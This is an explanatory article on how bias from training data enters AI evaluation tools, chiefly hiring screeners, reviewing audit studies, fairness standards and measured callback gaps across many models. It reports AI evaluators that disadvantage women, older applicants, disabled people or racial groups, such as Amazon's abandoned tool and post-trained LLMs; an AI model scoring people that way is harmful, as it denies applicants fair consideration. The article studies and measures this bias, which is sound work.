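# Bias from training data in AI evaluation tools: how it arises, how to find it and how to reduce it

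## What evaluation tools do and what counts as bias in them

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or summarises people or projects to help someone decide about them. Employers use evaluators to sift job applications, schools use them to mark written work, and journals and research funders use them to assess papers and proposals. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. An evaluator is biased, in the sense used here, if it treats cases systematically differently in ways that do not reflect the qualities it is meant to judge. Concern about this bias predates LLMs, and social scientists developed the main method of testing for it even earlier, to study human employers.

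### One application, from submission to decision

The steps are easiest to see in hiring. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on automated recruitment. One example in the ICO's *Key findings* is a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Suppose a graduate applies to such a company. The form starts with fixed yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and a simple rule rejects anyone who answers "no". An evaluator then processes the CV and written answers and produces a short summary for the recruiter, a score for fit (say 62 out of 100) and a place in a ranked list (say 3,140th).

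What happens next depends on the company's threshold. If it is 60, a hiring manager sees the summary and the score and decides whether to offer an interview, but at 65 the company may reject the application before any recruiter has opened it. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains this possibility to applicants.

Even when a person is involved, they may not be deciding much. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose system marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts those red rejections as fully automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. It contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every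 candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding.

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to for *Recruitment rewired* believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. The report draws on more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026, so its findings are a snapshot and can't be used to estimate national percentages. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. This matters for bias because human attention goes mostly to the top of the list, so interviewers may well notice when a score was too high but don't meet the candidates who were wrongly scored too low.

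### Tools built on past decisions, and general models with instructions

Older screening tools learn from one organisation's records. A developer takes the files of earlier applicants and the organisation's decision on each, and builds a program that predicts the decision from the file. A medical school in London used such a program, with rules drawn from data on its previous admissions decisions, for its first sift of applicants. By 1988 it was known that the program discriminated systematically against women and against people with non-European-sounding names.

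A general LLM needs only instructions in a prompt to evaluate candidates. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a prompt of a few lines that told the model it was an HR hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Commercial products add more steps. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant turns a job description and a hiring manager's notes into a list of qualifications, then builds a pool of matching candidates, according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*. The recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly reported that it has been on general sale since September 2025.

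An employer trying to find the source of a bias in the older kind of tool would have to look at the data in its own files. For an LLM, it would have to look at a large body of text and human feedback that it did not choose and usually cannot inspect.

That material enters in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection and picks up patterns in how people have written about one another. In post-training, developers train the resulting base model further on example answers and feedback, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Either stage can leave a bias. Gao and colleagues suggest that models picked up the preference for white applicants seen in human hiring from pretraining data, and that post-training later pushed some models past neutral into the opposite preference. This remains a hypothesis because they tested finished models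 and so could not separate the effects of the two stages.

### Bias, error, real differences and disputed criteria

Some wrong or unequal scores result from random error, which, unlike bias, has no consistent direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025), which of two answers was better, and repeated the question 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so less evenly matched pairs may well produce fewer flips. GPT-4o-mini also favoured whichever answer came first in 21 of the 29 tasks. This is a bias because it leans one way and an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality. Repeating the question reduces random error. In this experiment, a majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average,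 to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Repetition does not reduce bias, because the majority leans the same way as the single runs.

Scores can differ between groups without bias if the groups differ in the quality being measured. An employer who needs a Portuguese translator will probably see higher scores for applicants from Brazil than for applicants from Norway, because the job requires fluency and Brazilians are more likely to have it. The evaluator would be biased if it gave a fluent applicant a lower score for being Norwegian.

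The hardest cases are those in which people disagree about what an evaluator should measure. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a 2022 economics paper by Kline, Rose and Walters, mentions a lawsuit that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against a trucking company in 2019. The commission alleged that the company's physical abilities test for job applicants disadvantaged women. Such a test could measure strength accurately and still be the wrong test if the job does not need that much strength, so checking an evaluator's accuracy will not settle this kind of dispute.

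The law mainly addresses bias that involves a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law forbids discriminating on. In American employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex, colour, religion and national origin. A 1967 statute protects people aged 40 or over, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

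An evaluator can respond to a protected attribute without being told it, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a feature that reveals a protected attribute or stands in for it. The year someone left school indicates their age, and a first name often indicates sex and ethnicity, so deleting the boxes for sex and race from a form leaves much of that information in place. Some recruitment tools have used proxies on purpose. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, on audits carried out in 2023 and 2024, lists tools that look for candidates who might make a workforce more diverse, based on their predicted or inferred gender, ethnicity or age. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) notes that the auditors found some tools inferring gender and ethnicity from people's names and treated this as unfair processing.

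### Two standards of fairness

People who call a selection tool fair may mean that it meets either of two standards. One is identical treatment, which requires the same result for two cases that differ only in a protected attribute. The other is similar selection rates, which requires the tool to advance roughly the same share of each group. These standards are different, as an example with small numbers can show.

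Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the employer asks for a certificate that 50 applicants in group A and 25 in group B hold. A tool that advances every certificate holder and nobody else treats both groups identically, since changing an applicant's group would not change their result. But it advances 50% of group A and 25% of group B, an impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) of 0.5.

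Now suppose the employer wants equal rates and has the tool advance 30 people from each group. It advances 30 of the 50 certificate holders in group A, and all 25 holders plus five people without the certificate in group B. Both groups now have a rate of 30%, but the tool no longer treats applicants identically, because it rejects 20 certificate holders in group A while advancing five people without the certificate in group B.

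If both groups held the certificate equally often, the first tool would meet both standards. Disagreements over which standard to apply therefore tend to be about whether the certificate measures something the job needs, and why fewer people in group B have it. Requiring identical treatment protects each individual but does not rule out a bad criterion. Comparing selection rates can reveal a bad criterion or a hidden proxy even when nobody knows how the tool works inside, but the comparison alone cannot show whether a gap comes from a bad criterion or a real difference in quality.

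American law recognises both concerns. Kline and colleagues distinguish disparate treatment, in which an employer acts on the protected attribute itself, from practices that target something else but have disparate effects on a protected group. The trucking case was about disparate effects. In another case from 2019, a plain example of disparate treatment, employees of a retail chain told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

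### The paired test and its human baseline

Identical treatment is hard to check from ordinary records. Two applicants who look alike in a survey may have looked different to the employer, who saw far more about them. Researchers tried to solve this by sending matched pairs of people, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. They matched the pairs on height, weight, dialect and even hairstyle, and trained them for days to interview alike. Critics replied that no two people are alike enough, and that the testers knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally act in ways that produced the expected result.

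Fictitious written applications avoid both problems. British researchers had been sending out matched applications since around 1970, and Bertrand and Mullainathan brought the method to Boston and Chicago in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They turned real résumés into fictitious ones and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. From Massachusetts birth certificates, they picked first names much more common among either white or Black people. They then asked passers-by in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Jerome, that people did not associate with the expected race. For most job adverts they sent two strong and two weak résumés, and randomly chose one of each to carry a Black-sounding name. Because the names were assigned at random, a consistent difference in replies could only come from the names.

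The researchers sent 4,870 résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of those with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. This callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applicants advanced, was 3.2 percentage points. Applicants with white-sounding names needed about 10 applications to get one callback, compared with about 15 for those with Black-sounding names. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, so the gap was wider among strong candidates than among weak ones.

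Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their study measured callbacks rather than job offers, that some employers may not have noticed the name or its racial association, and that many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names. A name might also suggest social class, although the researchers found little relationship between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name.

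Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending about 83,600 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They normally sent eight applications per job, in pairs with one Black and one white name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in the earlier study. Much of that difference arises because the overall contact rate was higher in the newer study, so a similar gap in points is a smaller proportion of it.

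Later papers sometimes misquote this result. Gao and colleagues give it as a 1.6-point gap after adjustment for employer and occupation. The average in the 2022 paper is 2.1 in both the abstract and the main regression; 1.6 appears there for other quantities, such as one estimate of how much the racial gap varies between companies. The discrepancy affects comparisons with language models, because the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) is larger than 1.6 but practically equal to 2.1.

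Discrimination also varied between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, which roughly cancelled out. An average gap of zero across many employers, or many kinds of job, is therefore weak evidence that each of them is unbiased.

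Large companies may already have used screening software, in which case this baseline is not purely human. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with the outside firm running a company's hiring website, which suggests that screening algorithms do not explain why some companies discriminated more than others. The algorithms could still have contributed slightly to the average gap.

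A paired test gives an AI evaluator two versions of the same case that differ only in one cue, such as the name, and compares the results. In field experiments, researchers could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they relied on chance to even out the other differences. An LLM can process the second version with no memory of the first, so the two can be otherwise identical. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models. A paired test detects only unequal treatment, and only for the cue that the tester thought to vary. An evaluator that gives the same résumé the same score under the names Emily and Lakisha may still advance far fewer Black applicants from a real pool if it rewards a postcode or hobby that fewer of them have.

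## How bias gets from training data into an evaluator

A paired test can show that an evaluator treats two groups differently, but not where the difference came from. The most convincing way to find the source is to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. That is too expensive for most pretraining, so researchers usually rely on weaker evidence. Some compare the same model before and after a stage of training, which can link a bias to that stage but not to particular texts. Others count words in the training data and check whether the model's output is skewed in the same direction, which makes a link plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

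### Past decisions used as labels

Older screening tools are trained to predict labels taken from an organisation's past decisions, such as "hired" or "rejected". If the people who made those decisions were biased, accurate predictions of what they would have decided are biased too.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018, for Reuters) reported that a team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) adds that the programs learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and that by 2015 their ratings for technical jobs had turned out not to be gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's".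 It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", according to the Reuters story as quoted by the blog Super Punch (2018).

Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral. But it abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out other forms of discrimination, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Bias may not have been the only reason, because the tool was also returning results almost at random, according to the version of the story in Arab News (2018).

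A shortage of women among the CVs does not fully explain the penalty. Suppose a company has 1,000 old applications, 100 of which contain the word "women's", and that it hired 10% of those 100 applicants and 10% of the rest. The word then doesn't help predict who was hired, so a program trained on those decisions gains no accuracy by marking it down, however rare it is. If the company had hired only 5% of the 100, marking the word down would make the program more accurate. Amazon's tool probably learned either from outcomes that differed between men and women or from how closely a CV resembled those of a mostly male group. Both explanations are inferences, because the public account comes from insiders who spoke to a reporter. The London medical school's program is a clearer case of inherited bias, since its rules came from the school's own admissions decisions.

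An LLM that works only from a prompt must have got its biases elsewhere.

### Who appears in pretraining text

Pretraining text covers some groups of people more than others. Most companies keep their pretraining text private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it trains its Olmo models on, so much of the research on the origins of bias uses those models.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined Dolma, the text used to pretrain OLMo 7B (2024). For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, and the most female was homemaker, at 84.8%. Women were less represented in the text than in the US workforce.

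The researchers then gave the base model neutral openings, such as the start of a sentence about an occupation's typical day, and counted the gendered words in the output. Occupations with few women in Dolma also had few in the output, and the output was more lopsided. Converted into shares, the average imbalance between the sexes was about 75 to 25 in Dolma and about 85 to 15 in the output.

This evidence is stronger than most because the researchers could compare the model with the text it had learned from. It is not proof, though, because they did not train a second copy of the model on text without the imbalance. Training data can over-represent subjects as well as people, which may be one reason evaluators favour some topics when they assess research.

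### Associations between groups and roles

A model gives a group lower scores only if it associates the group with something that matters for the job, such as a lack of experience. Appearing less often in text does not lower a group's scores by itself.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied one such association. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos the women were younger than the men. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 Large (2019) by measuring how strongly it linked 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", with each sex and with youth or age. Categories that the model linked more strongly with men also tended to be linked more strongly with older age, with a correlation of 0.87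 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations and then score them from 1 to 100. When the prompt gave a woman's name, the invented applicant was on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than when it gave a man's name. Older applicants received higher scores, and age helped men slightly more than women, by about 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The link to training data is inferred, because the researchers compared the model with online material in general and not with its own training text.

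*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examines how associations inside a model affect its decisions. The researchers identified patterns of activity in several models that represent a person's expertise. Changing only the demographic details in a prompt changed how closely a model's activity matched those patterns. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the patterns directly, hiring rates changed. In some cases, the demographic details affected the model's internal activity even though tests of its answers found no bias. The experiment did not trace the patterns back to any particular training text.

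### Example answers and human preferences

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, which often follows, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

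A few example answers can be enough to create a bias. In *f-INE* (2025), researchers added 50 slanted answers about each of several public figures to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 example answers. One of the added answers named two of Joe Biden's diplomatic initiatives and said critics thought they might be more about optics than change. A model trained on the mixture wrote negatively about those figures. Because the researchers added the slanted answers themselves, the experiment shows that the answers caused the bias, but not how common such answers are in the data developers actually use.

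Developers often use human preferences to train an LLM through a reward model, which learns to predict the answers people prefer and then scores the LLM's answers during training. The reward model is itself built from an existing LLM, so it can inherit that LLM's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values between reward models to the Llama and Gemma base models they were built on. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled for the source and quantity of the data. Some of what looks like bias from human feedback may therefore come from pretraining.

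In hiring, post-training can have a large effect. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each candidate's sex, race and disability outright. Ten of the base models had a matching post-trained version. Converted from the regression coefficients, the results for these pairs are as follows:

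- Base models selected women about 3% more often than otherwise identical men, and post-trained models about 13% more often.
- The advantage of Black over white candidates grew from about 2% to 10%.
- The penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to 8%.

The direction of racial bias has changed between model generations, so these figures hold only for the models tested.

To find out why disability fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 (2025). Among about 110,000 safety-related examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.1% for race and 5.8% for gender. But examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This fits the hiring results, but the researchers did not retrain the model with added examples about disability, so the explanation remains an inference.

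### Why counting words is not enough

Thaler and colleagues similarly suggested that more balanced training data had made OLMo 7B's output more balanced. After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote about women more often, and after preference training it over-represented them in most occupations. The fine-tuning examples were more balanced than Dolma, at 61% male to 39% female, and in the preference data the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones.

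That explanation does not work for a newer model. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of Olmo 3 7B (2025) write stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that did not state the worker's sex. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times after reinforcement learning. Yet female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. Going by the occupation counts, the model should have shifted towards men. Carpenters and mechanics also remained the least likely to be women, in line with the old stereotypes.

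A model can have a bias that its training data does not, so it isn't safe to assume that a bias was inherited. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares ClinicalBERT, a medical model from 2019, with the hospital records it learned from. Of 32 statistically significant associations between a patient's group and the language the model predicted, 21 contradicted the pattern in the records, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. ClinicalBERT is small and works differently from today's LLMs, so the proportion may not be the same for them.

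Influence functions are more precise than word counts. They estimate how a model's predictions would change if its developer retrained it without a given example. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training text may get a high influence score because it shares with the test question some other feature that tends to occur alongside the feature of interest. To check for this, the researchers trained one model with the relevant texts and another without them. Few people could afford to do that with a full-sized commercial LLM.

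### Ten models before and after post-training

Researchers can compare versions of the same model instead of tracing individual texts. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares versions of each of ten models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later.

Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two short applicant profiles, and the model had to choose which applicant to interview. The profiles gave a name, job title, degree, university, graduation year and skills, which the researchers sampled from real labour-market data. The researchers used ten vacancies from each of 76 occupations, most of which require a bachelor's degree. For every vacancy, they kept one applicant fixed and rewrote the other in eight variants, one for each combination of race (Black or white), sex (male or female) and age (under 35 or over 45). The name signalled race and sex, and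 the graduation year signalled age. They ran each variant 20 times, half of them with the applicants in reverse order, for a total of 121,600 calls to each model, both base and post-trained.

The callback rate is the share of the 20 runs in which the model chose the rewritten applicant. Because the two applicants also had different qualifications, the researchers adjusted for how closely each one's title, degree and skills matched the vacancy.

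Taken together, the base models called back older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. Post-training lowered older applicants' callbacks by a further 3.6 points. The table shows the difference in callback rate between older and younger applicants that Bone and colleagues measured for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Developer | Base version | Post-trained version |
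|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | Baidu | 0 | −2 |
| Falcon H1 | TII | −4 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | −1 | −2 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −6 | −13 |
| Granite 4 | IBM | 0 | −10 |
| Ministral 3 | Mistral | −2 | −6 |
| Moonlight | Moonshot AI | 0 | −5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | Nvidia | 0 | −5 |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | −5 | −9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | −3 | −1 |

The shifts for race and sex were smaller and less consistent. Post-training raised callbacks by 1.5 points for Black applicants and 1.1 points for women. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions disfavoured Black applicants by about 7 points, the shift for race is close to zero. The results for those two models fit the hypothesis of Gao and colleagues that post-training counteracts a preference for white applicants, but five of the other base models slightly favoured Black applicants.

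Post-training also made the models better at matching applicants to jobs. The fit between qualifications and vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates among base models and 16.5% among post-trained ones. Demographics explained about 1.5% in both. The improved matching complicates the comparison, because a base model whose decisions depend little on the profiles has less opportunity to discriminate. Some of the added age bias may come from the post-trained models responding more strongly to everything in a profile, including graduation year.

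The Allen Institute releases a version of Olmo after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could narrow down the source. The age gap rose from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, then changed little, to 9.4 after preference training and 9.3 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the largest improvement in matching applicants to vacancies. Gadhia and colleagues also found that most of the shift in Olmo 3 7B had happened by the end of this stage. Both results come from one model family, and neither shows which example answers were responsible.

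There are other reasons for caution. The profiles contain a job title but no work history, so an early graduation year may suggest slow career progress as well as age. The models are all open and can run on a single chip, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, post-training again counted against older applicants, but only by 0.075 points.

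### The case for pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To measure anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, asked again after mentioning 74%, and compared the answers.

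To separate the two stages, the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data of two models: T5-11B (2020), which has a version fine-tuned on the Flan dataset, and OLMo-7B (2024), which has one fine-tuned on Tulu-2. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared a fine-tuning dataset, the opposite of what we would expect if the biases came from fine-tuning data. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, on a scale where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 means that they are perfectly separate. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (both 2023) that other people had fine-tuned followed the same pattern.

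Even 0.104 is weak separation, so knowing the base model leaves a lot unexplained. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so the effect of "pretraining" in the main experiment reflects architecture as well as text.

The two studies can both be right because Itzhak and colleagues asked why fine-tuned models differ from one another, while Bone and colleagues asked how a model changes when its developer post-trains it. Suppose that older applicants face no gap in base model A and a gap of 5 points in base model B, and that post-training adds 5 points to each. The finished models have gaps of 5 and 10 points. The difference between them comes entirely from pretraining, even though post-training widened the gap in both.

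Some of Itzhak and colleagues' results show how pretraining and fine-tuning work together. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's score for valid arguments went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after it, and OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning made the bias visible in both models, but when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most versions of each model kept their original direction of bias. The researchers interpret this to mean that pretraining leaves a latent bias and fine-tuning affects how much of it appears in the answers. The studies also measured different things, and a model's susceptibility to anchoring may have little to do with how it treats a 50-year-old applicant.

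### Shared bias and systemic exclusion

Kline and colleagues found that human discrimination varies between employers. An applicant who meets it at one company may therefore do better at the next. That is less likely if the companies use evaluators with the same bias, such as the ten post-trained models in the table, which all disfavoured older applicants. In the extreme case, called systemic exclusion, all or nearly all of the evaluators in use reject the same person.

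To compute the exclusion rate, Bone and colleagues looked up the callback rate for each variant of each applicant in all ten models. A rate below 0.5 means that the model chose the competitor in more than half of the runs. An applicant was systemically excluded if the rate was below 0.5 in at least nine models, and the exclusion rate is the share of applicants who were excluded. An applicant who narrowly loses in nine models and wins every run in the tenth counts as excluded, but one who loses every run in eight models and narrowly wins in the other two does not.

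The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained ones excluded 17.3%. The rate would be about 1% if each model's preference were an independent coin flip, and around half if all ten models always agreed, since one applicant loses in every contest.

Most of that rise is unrelated to demographic bias. The average correlation between two models' decisions, with demographic differences averaged out, rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092. The models probably agreed more because they got better at recognising the stronger applicant, which is what an employer wants. The eight variants of an applicant have identical qualifications, so differences between groups reveal bias. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across all eight groups, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with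 2.9% to 8.3% for base models.

The overall exclusion rate depends heavily on the task. With ratings from 1 to 10, it was below 1% for base models and between 47% and 55% for post-trained ones, and age was again the main dividing factor. The 17.3% figure therefore does not predict exclusion in a real job market, where people apply for many vacancies against many different competitors.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides some evidence from real applicants, using data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for many employers. Forty-two of its models each served more than one company, so an applicant who failed one of them failed at every company using it. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. When a simulation had everyone apply everywhere, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one model, so exclusion also depends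 on where people apply.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the idea that shared algorithms leave more people without work. Suppose several companies rank the same applicants in the same order. The first hires the top candidate, who leaves the pool, and the next hires the best of those remaining. If the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, as many people end up without a job as when every company uses a different algorithm, unless the companies waste time chasing the same candidates. Sharing an algorithm does change who those people are. If this is right, the rise in overall exclusion to 17.3% matters less than it seems, but the gap between older and younger applicants matters just as much.

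## Bias in scoring and ranking people

How much a model's preference affects applicants depends partly on the form of its answer. Hiring tools mostly use four kinds of answer: a yes or no, a numerical score, a choice between two candidates, and a list ranked by text similarity. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, the bias against older applicants was clear when models chose between two people but slight when they rated people one at a time.

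### How a small preference becomes a different outcome

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% when an application has one name on it and 48% when it has another. If the tool takes the more probable answer, only the first applicant advances. If the probabilities were 93% and 89%, the gap would be the same, but both applicants would advance. Bias in yes-or-no answers therefore affects borderline applicants, and a test that uses mostly strong or mostly weak applicants may miss it.

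The answer format can also hide real differences in quality. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six answer formats on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, using four open models. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered the average score given by MiniMax-M3 (2026) from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted both versions every time.

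Scores show smaller differences, but someone has to choose a passing score. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who changed models and kept a cut-off of 60 would apply a different standard without knowing it.

A cut-off can also turn a trivial difference in score into a rejection. Suppose 400 people apply and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores. Maya's CV earns 81.8 out of 100, which puts her 19th, just ahead of applicants with 81.6 and 81.4. If the evaluator takes half a point off her score because of her name but leaves theirs unchanged, she drops to 81.3, comes 21st and doesn't get an interview.

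The effect of the half point on Maya's whole group depends on how strict the cut-off is. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a cut-off that passes 5% of other applicants passes 4.5% of Maya's group, an impact ratio of 0.90. If the employer lowers the cut-off so that half of the others pass, 48% of her group pass, and the ratio is 0.96. The strict cut-off therefore puts her group at a greater relative disadvantage, even though the gap in percentage points is smaller (0.5 points instead of 2).

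Asking a model to choose between two candidates can magnify a preference, because it has to pick one even if it would have scored them equally. When a tie is possible, the preference may disappear. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that five models declared a tie whenever two applications were identical except for one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby. Real applicants rarely have identical CVs, though, so a tie option would help less in practice.

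Some tools rank CVs by text similarity instead of asking a model for a judgement. An embedding model converts each CV and the job description into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. The tool then ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the job description, which measures how closely the two directions agree and equals 1 when they are the same. Because a name is part of the text, changing it changes the numbers slightly. This may be enough to change the order, since good and bad matches often have similar scores.

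### Text similarity and white-associated names

The best-known test of this method is now mainly of historical interest. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) examined three embedding models from 2023 and 2024, all built on Mistral-7B, using 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Wilson and Caliskan gave each résumé a first name associated with Black or white men or women and the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

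For each job description, the researchers took the most similar résumés and checked whether the groups were equally represented among them. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of these tests, and female-associated names in 11.1%. Names associated with Black men did worst, with other groups favored over them in up to 100% of tests. These percentages measure how often a group had an advantage, not how large the advantage was, so they can't be compared with a gap in callback rates.

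The result for race also depended on how Wilson and Caliskan chose the names. Names that are common in text may produce different embeddings from rare ones, whatever race they suggest. The researchers matched Black and white names for frequency in two ways, and the choice of method could determine which group was favored in most tests. Shortening the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, raised the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. On average, a résumé from the right occupation had a similarity only 0.0437 higher than one from another occupation, so small irrelevant differences could change the ranking.

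### Fourteen models, from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues tested chat models with the yes-or-no format. They took 6,006 American entry-level job postings, chosen to resemble the companies in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, and made four pairs of profiles for each. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. For the gender test, they compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs per model.

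The table gives the callback gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means white or male applicants had the higher callback rate, and a negative gap means Black or female applicants did. Gaps in brackets could easily be zero.

| Model | Release date given | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
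| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
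| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white applicants and the only one that clearly favoured men. Nine later models favoured Black applicants, and four showed no clear racial gap. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

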